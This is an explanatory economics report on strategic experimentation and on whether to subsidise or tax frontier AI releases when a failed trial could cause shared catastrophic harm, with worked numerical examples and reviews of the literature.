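# Paying AI developers to experiment when a failed trial could harm everyone

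## Why rivals experiment too little, and what the usual remedies assume

Economists call it strategic experimentation when several parties face an option of unknown quality, trying it is costly, and all of them can see what happens to whoever tries it. Health authorities weighing a new drug and oil companies with neighbouring plots are both in this situation. A trial, in the broad sense, is any action someone takes partly to learn how a technology behaves. The theory's central finding is that rivals left to themselves run too few trials, and economists have worked out subsidies, prizes and other remedies that get them to run more.

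Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of their day, also learn from one another's trials. Some trials are tests inside a company. Others are releases, in which a developer makes a system available for real use. A release that goes wrong can hurt people who had no say in it, and in the worst case it could do severe, irreversible harm to everyone, including the developer. Whether the economists' remedies still make sense in that case depends on their assumptions, which are easiest to see in the argument that produced them.

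### Why the trials stop too early

The standard model starts from a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers. One lever pays a known amount. The other might pay more or might pay nothing, and a gambler can only find out by pulling it and giving up the known amount in the meantime. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) give many gamblers the same unknown lever and let them watch each other's results. Each pull then informs everyone, which economists call an information spillover. Every player is therefore tempted to free-ride by waiting for somebody else to pull the lever and learning from the result. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing "encouragement effect", in which a player may experiment more today because good results will lead others to experiment, and their later trials will be informative too. This effect reduces free-riding but doesn't eliminate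 it.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, built a simpler version in which one can calculate the shortfall. The safe option yields a steady amount s. The risky option is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. A bad one never yields anything, while a good one yields lump sums at random moments, worth g per unit of time on average, with g larger than s. Nobody knows at the outset which kind it is, so the players share a probability p that it is good. A single success by anyone proves that it is good. Until then, p falls as trials continue without success, and at some level of p the risky option is no longer worth trying.

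For N players who act as one and maximise their joint income, that level is

p = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs],

where μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. The more players there are, the lower the level, because a success is worth more when more people can use it. Rivals behave differently. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all follow the same strategy, they give up at the level for N = 1, however many of them there are.

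Suppose a good option yields twice what the safe one does and μ is 1, so the formula reduces to 1/(N + 2). Five players acting together keep experimenting until the chance that the option is good falls to 1/7. Five rivals stop at 1/3, as a lone player would. If both groups start at even odds, the rivals will abandon a good option half the time, and the cooperating group will do so one time in six.

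Rivals stop experimenting too early because each counts only its own benefit from a trial. When the group of five ought to stop, one more trial brings each player a benefit worth about a fifth of the trial's cost, so the five benefits together just cover it. But the player who runs the trial bears the whole cost, and so quits long before that point. Rivals also experiment too slowly. Well before they quit, they start putting only part of their effort into the risky option, each hoping that the others will do the rest. Keller and colleagues did find equilibria in which players take turns experimenting in smaller and smaller doses and together come close to the right amount of experimentation, though still too slowly.

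These results assume that players react only to current beliefs and ignore who did what in the past. In *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady relaxed this assumption and proved that efficient equilibria exist whenever payoffs contain some continuous random noise. Free-riding is therefore a strong tendency in these games but not a mathematical necessity, which leaves the question of whether people actually do it.

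People do seem to free-ride on each other's experiments. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had subjects play a game in which they could learn from each other's experiments. They observed behaviour consistent with free-riding, along with some things the theory does not predict, such as "lonely pioneers" and frequent switching. The best field evidence comes from the North Sea. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, used drilling records from 1964 to 1990 to estimate how companies traded off drilling now against waiting for a neighbour's result. A company had about a 64% chance of learning the outcome of a rival's well. In simulations, removing the incentive to free-ride brought exploration forward by about a year and a half and raised the industry's surplus by 52%. These figures depend on the estimated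 model, since North Sea exploration without free-riding was never observed.

The same logic applies to launching a product. Abramowicz and Duffy (2008), in *Intellectual Property for Market Experimentation*, point out that the first firm to enter a market reveals whether customers want the product, and its competitors learn this for free. The first firm may have a first-mover advantage, meaning the extra market share or power that comes from releasing before a rival. Abramowicz and Duffy argue that this advantage is sometimes too small to make up for the information the firm gives away.

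### Five developers and one trial

A small example shows what the remedies do. Five developers could each run a certain trial, and only one of them needs to. Running it costs that developer 10 and yields information worth 4 to each of the five. The developer would lose 6 (4 − 10 = −6), so none of them runs it. But the five together would gain 10 (5 × 4 − 10 = +10), so the trial is worth running. Any subsidy above 6 makes the trial profitable for the developer who runs it, so it gets run.

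A developer who expects a rival to accept the subsidy can gain 4 by doing nothing. With a subsidy between 6 and 10, each of the five developers would like the trial to happen but might prefer that another accept the money. A funder can keep them from waiting for one another by naming the developer who will run the trial.

Cost-sharing is the most direct remedy. A government reimburses a fixed fraction of what a firm spends on trials, and in the example any fraction above 60% is enough. Besanko, Tong and Wu (2017), in *Subsidizing Research Programs with "If" and "When" Uncertainty*, extended the model of Keller and colleagues to the case where the government does not know how promising the firms think a project is. They found that reimbursing a fraction of spending can stimulate private investment, but a grant that requires a firm to spend a minimum amount on the project can suppress it. When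 firms compete and public money costs nothing to raise, the ideal policy removes the free-riding by combining reimbursement with an unrestricted grant.

A prize pays for success instead of effort. If the trial in the example has an even chance of success, a prize that goes only to a successful developer has to exceed 12 to be worth more than 6 before the trial. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, showed that a contest that splits the prize equally among all who succeed by a deadline, and reveals no results until then, can produce more innovation than the obvious design, which gives the whole prize to the first to succeed and announces every success at once. Contestants who do not hear that the others have failed stay hopeful for longer.

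Under a third arrangement, the public pays one designated experimenter to run the trial and publish the result, spending 10 to create a benefit of 20. Less has been written directly about this arrangement, although Charles, in *Information Externalities*, reviewed work on whether the US federal government could supply information to oil drillers.

Developers can also pool their trials. If five of them split the cost of a trial, each pays 2 for information worth 4 to it, and they need no subsidy once they have agreed. Besanko and colleagues found that allowing firms to form a research consortium lowers the rate of public reimbursement and still increases both the pace and the total amount of research. *Cooperative Institutions for Sharing in the Oil Industry* (1980) describes similar private arrangements, formed without government help, through which companies trade exploration results.

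The last of the main remedies is an exclusive right over trial data. If the developer who runs the trial may keep the result secret and sell it, any price above 1.5 from each of the other four covers the shortfall of 6. Abramowicz and Duffy make a similar case for market exclusivity as a reward for entering first. But secrecy leads others to repeat trials whose outcome somebody already knows. UK rules let an oil company keep its well data private for about five years. In Hodgson's simulations, both shorter and longer periods could raise the industry's surplus. Immediate publication raised it most, by 28%, but a period of seven and a half years also did better than those close to it, because it gave companies less reason to wait for each other.

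### What all five remedies take for granted

A remedy for underexperimentation is any payment, right or rule meant to make free-riding developers run more trials. The five remedies above all assume that the loss from a failed trial falls on the developer who ran it, that the loss is bounded, and that everyone survives to use the result.

All three assumptions appear in the model of Keller and colleagues. One player's actions affect another's income only by changing the other's beliefs. At worst, a player who chooses the risky option earns nothing and forgoes the safe income s. The game never ends, and every player remains in it, able to take up whichever option turns out to be better.

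The most important assumption is that the experimenter bears the full loss from a trial. The experimenter then ignores only the benefits to other people, so it can err only by running too few trials, and a funder who knows nothing else about the technology still knows to encourage more of them. The usual remedies also assume that the loss is bounded, so a finite payment can cover it, and that the developer survives a failed trial and can use what it learned. Knowing that an option is bad is worth 4 to a developer who can still act on it and nothing to one who cannot.

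In the oil and drug examples, bad news is just a long run of disappointing results, which might seem to explain why the theory favours more trials. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, examined trials that reveal danger through accidents. Their example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787.

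In their model, each firm chooses between a familiar machine with a known running cost and a new one that breaks down at random. A good new machine breaks down rarely or never, a bad one more often, and every breakdown costs money. All the new machines are of the same quality, so a breakdown at one firm is evidence that the other firms' new machines are bad too. A stretch without breakdowns makes every firm more confident that the new machines are good.

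The rivals still experiment too little. Keller and Rady's charts assume two players and a good machine that never fails. With the values they chose, two firms acting together would try the new machine as long as the chance that it is bad stays below 50%, while a firm alone would try it below 40%. Two rivals in the symmetric equilibrium experiment as much as a joint planner would only when that chance is below 33%. Above 33% they hold back part of their effort, and at about 46% they stop. Having a rival therefore makes each firm bolder than a lone firm, because an accident-free record encourages the other to join in, but not as bold as would be best for the pair.

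So bad news alone does not overturn the case for subsidies. Strictly, the lack of a firm ceiling on losses does not either, since Keller and Rady let the loss from a breakdown vary at random and require only that its average be known. The usual conclusion holds because each accident harms only the player whose machine failed, while rivals learn from it unharmed. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, changed this so that everyone bears the loss from a breakdown. If a shared risk of that sort is added to the five-developer example, a subsidy above 6 is no longer certain to be an improvement.

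### Tests, releases and two kinds of sandbox

The three assumptions fit some kinds of AI trial better than others. A test is a trial that a developer runs to learn, under conditions meant to limit what can go wrong. An evaluation, for instance, is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Its ordinary costs, staff time and computing power, fall on whoever runs it, much as in the example. A release puts the system to real use, even if only by the developer's own employees. Developers often learn more from a release than from a test, because real users do things that no tester thought of. But a release also creates a harm spillover, which is the part of the damage from a trial that falls on people other than the developer who ran it.

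A test can be more dangerous than a release. It can escape its limits, and a careless test of a highly capable system may threaten more people than releasing a less capable one to a few dozen users. It therefore helps to have a separate term for information about a system's dangers that someone gains at much lower risk to others than a release would bring. This report calls such information safe evidence, though "safe" is a matter of degree.

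The word "sandbox" causes particular confusion. Engineers use it for a computing environment meant to keep the system under test from affecting the outside world, while lawyers use it for a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement that lets a firm try a product on limited terms under a regulator's supervision. Those terms may limit how many customers the firm can serve, or for how long, but they need not isolate anything technically. A company could offer an AI adviser to a thousand paying customers over the open internet while inside a regulatory sandbox. That trial would be a release, and the customers would bear any harm the adviser did.

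## How a subsidy does damage when everyone shares the harm

Suppose the trial in the five-developer example is a release with a small chance p of causing a shared catastrophe, meaning severe, irreversible harm to everyone, including the experimenter. The trial still costs 10 and still gives each developer information worth 4. A catastrophe would do 10,000 worth of harm in total, of which the developer who ran the trial would bear 1%, or 100. These figures are arbitrary, but they let us calculate the risk at which a subsidy starts to do harm.

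### What the developer leaves out

Let n be the number of developers, c the cost of the trial, v the worth of the information to each developer, D the total loss from a catastrophe and s the share of that loss that falls on the experimenter. The developer who runs the trial can expect

−c + (1 − p)v − psD,

while society as a whole, developers included, can expect

−c + (1 − p)nv − pD.

The factor 1 − p appears in both because information is useful only if there is still someone to use it. Subtracting the developer's payoff from society's leaves the effects on everyone else:

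(1 − p)(n − 1)v − p(1 − s)D.

The term before the minus sign is the information spillover to other developers, and the term after it is the harm spillover. This is the correct transfer because a developer who receives it for running the trial has the same stake in the trial as society does. When the transfer is negative, the developer should pay a tax.

With no risk, the correct transfer is 16, the value of the information to the other four. A transfer of just over 6 was enough to get the developer to run this trial, but a transfer of 16 would lead it to the right decision whatever the trial cost.

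| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Developer's payoff without a transfer | Society's payoff | Correct transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | +10.0 | +16.0 |
| 0.05% | −6.1 | +5.0 | +11.0 |
| 0.10% | −6.1 | 0.0 | +6.1 |
| 0.16% | −6.2 | −6.0 | +0.1 |
| 1% | −7.0 | −90.2 | −83.2 |

The trial stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 0.10%, and the correct transfer turns negative at about 0.16%. Between those two levels, the formula still gives a subsidy, but it is too small to get the developer to run the trial. At a risk of 0.13%, for example, the subsidy is about 3, and the developer would need more than 6.

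Suppose a funder knows that rivals experiment too little but overlooks the risk, and offers a subsidy of 8. If p is 1%, a developer who accepts can expect a gain of about 1 (−7 + 8), so the trial goes ahead, and society can expect to lose about 90. Without the subsidy, free-riding would have prevented this bad trial, because each developer would have waited for another to run it.

The same subsidy would keep the trial attractive to a developer until p reached about 1.9%, roughly nineteen times the level at which the trial stops being worthwhile for society. The 1% share of the harm assumed here is probably too high. A company of ten thousand people makes up roughly a millionth of humanity. If it cared only about its own share of a harm that fell equally on everyone, it would accept the subsidy at any risk up to about 50%. Real executives presumably care about other people too, which lowers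 that figure by an amount no funder can observe.

The subsidy does damage here more because the loss is shared than because it is large. If the developer bore all 10,000 itself, it would expect to lose 106 from the trial at a 1% risk, and a subsidy of 8 would not be enough to make it go ahead. The usual remedies would then be harmless even if the possible losses were enormous.

### Two errors that offset each other

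Developers in this example make two mistakes. They ignore what others would learn from a trial, which makes them too reluctant to experiment, and they ignore most of the harm to others, which makes them too willing. The mistakes partly cancel, so a policy that corrects only one can leave everyone worse off than no policy.

The same problem can arise with remedies that involve no public money. Suppose the five developers share the cost of the trial, paying 2 each. At a risk of 1%, each expects to gain about 1 after allowing for its own 1% of the harm. All five would agree to go ahead, though society would again expect to lose about 90. A developer who could leave the whole cost to others would welcome the trial at any risk below about 3.8%. Because 95% of the harm falls outside the group, agreement within the industry is weak evidence that a trial is worth running.

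Even without a subsidy, a first-mover advantage can undo the accidental protection that free-riding provides. If a successful release would also bring the developer 10 in business taken from its rivals, it could expect a gain of nearly 3 at a 1% risk. A tax would then be useful as a deterrent.

Economists had found cases where the government should tax research rather than subsidise it long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Petrakis and Poyago-Theotoky (1999), in *Technology Policy in an Oligopoly with Spillovers and Pollution*, modelled two firms whose research lowers their production costs. Each firm's research also lowers its rival's costs, so both do too little, and the standard answer is a subsidy. But lower costs lead the firms to produce more, and production pollutes. If a firm's research cuts its rival's costs by half as much as its own and there is no emissions tax, the best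 subsidy falls to zero when the steepness of the pollution damage reaches 1, on the model's scale of 0 to 2. Above that point, the government should tax research.

In Petrakis and Poyago-Theotoky's model, a tax on research makes up for the lack of a proper charge on pollution. Once the emissions tax is high enough, subsidising research is right again. They also found that tying the research subsidy to firms' efforts to cut emissions raises welfare. A shared catastrophe is harder to charge for than pollution, because a government can bill a polluter afterwards but cannot collect damages from a developer after a disaster that has destroyed the developer, the courts or both. Any charge therefore has to be for the risk and be collected before the trial.

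To set such a charge, a funder has to estimate p. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include systemic risk from rapid frontier development among the harms a tax might address, and they list measurement problems as one of the pitfalls. In the five-developer example, a funder who thinks the risk is 0.1% should offer a subsidy of 6, while one who thinks it is 1% should charge 83. It would be difficult to tell which of these risk estimates is right for any event that has never happened.

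### How little quiet trials teach

A record of uneventful trials does not prove that an experiment is safe. The medical paper *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons in particular not to assume that a technique is safe because nobody has yet been hurt. It explains a "rule of three" from the statistician Hanley. If an event has not occurred in N independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its chance per case is no more than about 3/N. After ten uneventful trials, that upper limit is still roughly 30% per trial. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 uneventful trials.

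The rule uses only the count of cases, and people usually know more than that. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting from an honest probability based on everything known, then updating it. They warn that using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later decisions that rely on it.

So let q be the probability that a technology is dangerous, and let λ be the chance that a dangerous one causes a catastrophe in any single trial. The risk of the next trial is p = qλ. If q starts at 10% and λ is 5%, that is 0.5%. A dangerous technology would get through ten trials without incident about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). After ten quiet trials, Bayes' rule therefore gives

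q = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 6.2%.

Running the ten trials carries about a 4% chance of catastrophe (0.10 × 0.40). If none occurs, the survivors can lower their estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous by less than four percentage points. The next trial still carries a risk of about 0.3%, three times the break-even level in the five-developer example. Getting below that level would take 34 trials in total without a catastrophe. Attempting them would carry about an 8.3% chance of catastrophe, when the initial chance that the technology was dangerous was only 10%.

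Choosing a different λ does not avoid this problem. A trial without a catastrophe is informative only to the extent that a dangerous technology would probably have caused one. If a dangerous technology caused a catastrophe in just 1% of trials, ten trials would be much safer to run, but completing all ten without a catastrophe would lower q only from 10% to 9.1%.

Quiet trials would also do little to settle arguments about the danger. With λ at 5%, ten of them multiply anyone's odds of danger by about 0.6. Someone who began at 50% ends up at 37%, and someone who began at 1% ends up at 0.6%. Both are less worried, but they disagree about as much as before.

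The calculation leaves out near misses and small failures because it allows a trial only two results, catastrophe or nothing. Many technologies give such warnings, and a trial that reliably produced them before anything worse could provide far more information for the same risk. Much of the case for learning by releasing AI depends on whether releases do this, which is an empirical question.

### When nobody can act on the bad news

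In the quiet-trials calculation, an experimenter's average belief about the technology does not change. Before the ten trials, there is a 4% chance of learning for certain that it is dangerous and a 96% chance that the estimated probability of danger will fall to 6.2%, which average out to the original 10%. Only the bad result is decisive, and in ordinary experiments it is also valuable because people can stop using whatever failed.

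Keller and Rady show how much the case for experimenting depends on being able to go back to the familiar machine after a breakdown. In the version of their model where good machines never fail, the expected cost of trying a new machine is the cost of committing to it permanently, less the value of being able to go back. If a breakdown left two cooperating firms unable to go back, they would accept at most a 25% chance that the new machine was bad, down from the 50% given earlier.

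A catastrophe that kills everyone, or permanently removes their ability to respond, puts trials in something like that position. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that trial and error cannot work for such dangers because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. He gives the first atomic test as a human-made example, since there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk for the purpose of making decisions, because people have to act on what they know at the time.

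If the atomic test had ignited the atmosphere, it would have shown that such a fire was possible, but that knowledge would have been worthless. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) lists the test and the sending of messages to extraterrestrials as precedents for a broader dilemma, whether to use a technology that might fail catastrophically or forgo its benefits. The five-developer formula includes a small loss of this kind, the value of the information forgone, but the true loss would be much larger for a technology that could cure diseases.

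### One generation at a time

The example so far involves a single decision. In a series of trials, each trial also changes what later experimenters believe, and therefore what they do. Pitsuwan analyzed this effect in the shared-harm version of Keller and Rady's model, where the players also take turns.

Each player is a generation that lives for two periods. When young, it chooses whether to use a risky technology and gets a private benefit b if it does. When old, it gets no benefit from the technology but can still be harmed by it. A dangerous technology causes an accident with probability λ each time a generation uses it, and a safe one never does. An accident does 1 unit of harm to the young, who caused it, and the same to the old, who did not. Everyone sees what happened. After a period without an accident, q falls, as in the calculation above. After an accident, everyone knows that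 the technology is dangerous and gives it up, because b is smaller than λ.

In equilibrium, every generation uses the technology if q is below some cutoff. Suppose b = 0.1, λ = 0.5, and a loss in the next period counts for 80% of a loss today. A generation that thought only about its youth would use the technology whenever q was below 20%, where its benefit equals its own expected loss. But generations also think about old age, which can raise or lower the cutoff.

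A young generation may hold back because using the technology without an accident would encourage the next generation to use it too, and the first generation would still be alive to suffer any accident that followed. That reasoning can lower the cutoff to 14.3%. Alternatively, it may expect the next generation to use the technology regardless. Then abstaining won't protect it in old age, so it might as well take the benefit first. An accident now would also reveal the danger and stop the next generation from causing another. This reasoning can raise the cutoff to 33.3%. Each expectation about the next generation is self-fulfilling, so any cutoff between 14.3% and 33.3% is an equilibrium.

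A planner who cared about all generations would choose 25%. The planner is more cautious than the young because it counts the harm to the old, but bolder because it counts what later generations learn. The model therefore has some equilibria with too much experimentation and others with too little, and nothing in it determines which one a society ends up in.

How much people care about the future also matters. If a loss in the next period counted 50% as much as a loss today, every equilibrium would involve too much experimentation, and at 90% every equilibrium would involve too little. Knowing only that there is both a shared harm and an information spillover is therefore not enough to decide whether to subsidise or tax experimentation.

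Pitsuwan also changed the rules of the game. The table gives the results for the same three numbers.

| Version of the game | Equilibrium cutoffs for q | Best cutoff for q |
|---|---|---|
| An accident hurts both generations for one period | 14.3% to 33.3% | 25% |
| An accident hurts only the generation that caused it | 20% | 42.9% |
| As in the top row, but young and old decide with equal power | 8.3% to 12.5% | 25% |
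| An accident does irreversible damage | 9.1% to 14.3% | 5.8% |

When an accident harms only the generation that caused it, the harm spillover disappears and the only remaining problem is too little experimentation. The reason differs slightly from the one in the standard theory, where people wait for others to produce a free result. Here, each generation dies before it can benefit from what its successors do with the knowledge. A subsidy is the right response, as it is for rival oil companies.

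Giving the old an equal say leads to far too little experimentation, because the decision-makers count the harm to everyone alive but still ignore the value of the information to generations not yet born. This is the opposite of the error a badly aimed subsidy makes, and a tax or veto that addresses only the harm spillover could cause it too. Pitsuwan found that giving the young somewhat more than half the power can produce a better result.

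The irreversible version of the game is the closest to a shared catastrophe. Pre-emption vanishes, because damage that a generation causes while young now lasts into its old age. All the equilibrium cutoffs fall below the 20% that a generation thinking only of its youth would have chosen in the reversible game, but the best cutoff is lower still. Every equilibrium now involves too much experimentation, because a generation counts the damage over two periods while the planner counts it for ever. Pitsuwan's formulas imply that this holds for any values of the three numbers.

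A subsidy makes matters worse in this version. Paying each young generation an extra 0.05 for using the technology would move the equilibria to between 13.6% and 21.4%. The best cutoff would stay at 5.8%, since the payment only transfers money.

### Rivals who move at the same time

AI developers do not wait a generation for their turn, so the result would be less persuasive if it depended on turn-taking. In *Threatening thresholds*, Diekert (2017) studied players who act simultaneously and can cause an irreversible collapse. One of his examples is a freshwater reservoir with several users. If the water falls below a certain level, salt water gets in and ruins the reservoir permanently. The users don't know that level, but they do know that past use has been safe. Each user decides how much more to draw.

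A user who draws more from the reservoir keeps all of the extra water but bears only part of the increased risk, which encourages too much experimentation. If the reservoir survives, all users learn that the higher level of use is safe and can share in it. The user who took the risk ignores the other users' gain, which encourages too little experimentation. Diekert could not rule out cases where this second effect is stronger, but he found conditions under which it is not, and he concluded that users will experiment too much in most cases. Under the standard theory, they would instead learn too slowly.

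Experimentation also follows a different pattern in Diekert's model, where users expand once or not at all. Surviving a step shows that the new level is safe but not how close the threshold is, so users gain nothing by splitting the same increase into several smaller steps. The more valuable the current safe level of use is, the less willing they are to gamble. The model also always has a bad equilibrium, in which everyone expects the others to drain the reservoir and therefore joins in.

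In Pitsuwan's model, any use of the technology can cause an accident, even after many safe uses. In Diekert's, once the reservoir has survived being drawn down to a certain level, that level is safe for ever. AI probably carries some of both kinds of risk. A system that has been in wide use for a year without disaster is probably fairly safe to keep using in the same way, though new users may still find new ways to do harm with it. Releasing a much more capable system is more like drawing the reservoir down to an untried level. In both models, a record without accidents does little to show that the next such step is safe.

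### Where the argument fails

Nothing above implies that trials with some shared risk are always bad. In the formula, the trial is worth running whenever p is below

(nv − c) / (nv + D),

and most releases of ordinary software are surely far below any such limit. The limit also depends on the stakes. Doubling D roughly halves it, and adding benefits for people outside the industry raises it. The example gave such people nothing except a share of the harm. If a successful release would also bring the public benefits worth about 91, society would break even at a risk of 1%. Disagreement about whether to subsidise a release can therefore come from different views of its benefits as easily as from different views of its dangers.

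The argument also fails when harm is bounded and modest. At a risk of 1%, the trial is worthwhile as long as the total loss is below 980. With a loss of 500, the correct transfer is a subsidy of about 11, which is less than the 16 that would be right without the risk but enough to get the trial run. If people can also repair the damage, they can still use what they learned, so bad news regains its value. A chatbot that gives a thousand customers poor financial advice is an example. Its developer should compensate them, but the economists' usual remedies need only modest adjustment.

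The most disputed exception to the backfire argument is a trial that lowers later risk by more than the risk it adds. Suppose that releasing a system now, at a 1% risk of catastrophe, would reveal flaws that developers could then fix in more powerful systems. If surviving the release reduced the later chance of catastrophe by just over 0.9 percentage points, society would break even. With a reduction of 2 points, the correct transfer would change from a tax of 83 to a subsidy of about 113, because nearly all of the extra safety would go to people other than the developer. In that case, it would be harmful to tax the release rather than subsidize it.

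A related objection is that a subsidy might reduce the overall danger if it only brings a release forward. The paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, as quoted in 2PM's blog post *Strategy* (2026), distinguishes "transition risk", which comes from running advanced experiments, from "state risk", which comes from remaining in a dangerous condition. If the same experiments will happen anyway, running them sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged and can shorten exposure to state risk.

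In the five-developer example, by contrast, the subsidy causes a trial that would not otherwise have taken place, so it adds to the total. According to the quoted passage, faster experimentation is also more dangerous if risk rises more than in proportion to its pace, as it would if developers who hurried had less time to understand each result before producing the next. Even then, according to the same passage, the pace that minimises total risk is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

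## The case for learning by releasing

Most advocates of early release accept that AI can cause harm. They disagree with their critics mainly about how to discover those harms. If some harms appear only when ordinary people use a system, delaying its release delays their discovery, and the harms may be larger when they finally appear. People can also learn from small, early failures how to cope before a bigger one happens.

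### Harms that appear only in use

Part of the argument is that small tests can miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A test with a thousand volunteers would have about a 1% chance of including even one such case. A release to ten million people would produce about a hundred, probably enough for the developer to see a pattern and fix the problem. Those hundred people would have been seriously harmed, but a developer who ran only the small test would most likely have missed the problem and released the system anyway.

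Other harms would go undetected in a test of any size because they depend on how a whole society reacts. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2025), builds the main formal case for release around such harms. A 2024 manuscript of the paper gives schools as an example. Generative AI may make students harder to assess and so demotivate them, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. A short trial might detect only the bad effect and lead people to hold back a useful tool. A trial of a social media algorithm could lead to the opposite mistake, because the algorithm may look harmless at first and change people's behaviour only after wide adoption.

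If people can discover such harms only by using AI, a pause achieves little, because it delays that discovery along with the benefits. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, points out that the case for a pause depends on learning something during it. Other economists think people can learn a good deal just by waiting.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued against "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything until they have shown that it will do no harm. Technologies that create dangers often protect people from other dangers, so a society that follows this rule loses safety as well as convenience. Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear.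 When nobody can tell which possible dangers will turn out to be real, money spent on preventing the wrong ones is wasted, while a general ability to recover is useful against all of them.

Wildavsky thought anticipation made more sense than trial and error for dangers that were likely and well understood. Where he did recommend trials, he wanted many different people to run small ones, so that no single error would be large. He died in 1993, before any AI system was released to hundreds of millions of people, so he never addressed whether such a release counts as a small trial.

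AI companies have put a similar idea into practice. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that one must ship products and learn. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), the company argued that gradual releases give the public and its institutions time to adapt, whereas releasing one very powerful system after a long silence would not. It also acknowledged that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and said it would then change its plans for continuous deployment. OpenAI still paused some of its own work in 2026.

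### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a similar position on a forecast. They expect AI to spread through society at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, which would leave time to notice problems and respond. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy and to rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. In their view, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal. They argue against heavy restriction, but it doesn't follow that anyone should pay developers to release more.

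Narayanan and Kapoor have since answered a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but disagrees that its risks do. The critic points to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new domains, which would justify limits on what companies may release. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* replies by describing the drawbacks of such limits and proposing ways to build resilience without them. It also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance weakens the case for early release, because small failures help society learn to cope only if someone funds the work.

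Stephen Downes, who does not agree with the reply, summarises its three objections to extraordinary intervention: it tends to restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, it limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal processes of government. The first objection is persuasive for misinformation or bad medical advice, where the harm is painful but survivable. It is less persuasive for a shared catastrophe, because a government that waited for demonstrated harm would be too late to prevent it.

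How much that matters depends on how long AI remains a normal technology. Kapoor and colleagues' *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), written with people who expect much faster change, describes AI as mostly a normal, tool-like technology before the possible arrival of strong artificial general intelligence. It forecasts that AI will remain too unreliable for settings that demand high assurance until at least 2029. The two camps therefore agree on much about the near term, but their agreement covers only the period before strong artificial general intelligence, and those who expect faster change worry most about cases where it has arrived.

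The thesis also implies that one release can teach only so much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that people had become more receptive to their essay after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. They asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product update could change their view of where AI was heading.

### A planner who learns by adopting

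Gans models how much risk the learning is worth. In the manuscript's version, a planner chooses how widely society uses AI in each of two periods, from not at all (0) to fully (1). Full use brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, which has probability μ, full use also does damage d, which is larger than b. The benefit and any damage are proportional to use.

The planner may not notice the damage at first. If AI is harmful and the level of use in the first period is x, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x. Full use therefore reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, 10% use has a 10% chance of revealing any harm, and with no use the planner learns nothing. A payoff in the second period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff in the first.

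Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9. A planner who ignored learning would adopt AI only if 1 − 3μ were positive, which requires the chance of harm, μ, to be below about 33%. If the chance is 40%, full adoption has an expected first-period payoff of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. The planner stops using AI if it proves harmful, but there is a 60% chance that it proves harmless and brings a second-period benefit worth 0.9 today. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.34, so the planner should adopt AI despite the expected initial loss.

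This calculation assumes that the planner can reverse the decision. In that case, full adoption is better than none whenever

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

which is 49% with these numbers. Partial adoption is never the best choice, because cutting use by half also halves the chance of learning.

Some releases are easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw an AI model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after publishing them. Habits and institutions can be just as hard to reverse once people have rebuilt their work around a system.

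So suppose that adoption can rise in the second period but never fall. A planner who discovers harm must then live with whatever level of use the first period established. The best level is now often somewhere in between:

x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)].

At a 30% chance of harm, the planner chooses 59% adoption in the first period. If no harm comes to light, the planner's estimate of that chance falls to 15%, and adoption rises to 100% in the second period. Over the two periods, this choice is worth 0.28 on average, compared with 0.19 for adopting fully at once and 0.09 for waiting until the second period to adopt.

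When adoption is irreversible, valuing learning makes a planner adopt more slowly at some levels of risk and sooner at others. A planner who ignores learning adopts fully if the risk is below 33% and not at all above that. A planner who values learning adopts fully only below 21%, and between 21% and 33% holds back part of the adoption until the evidence arrives. Just above 33%, this planner still starts at about half, but past 37.5% adopts nothing.

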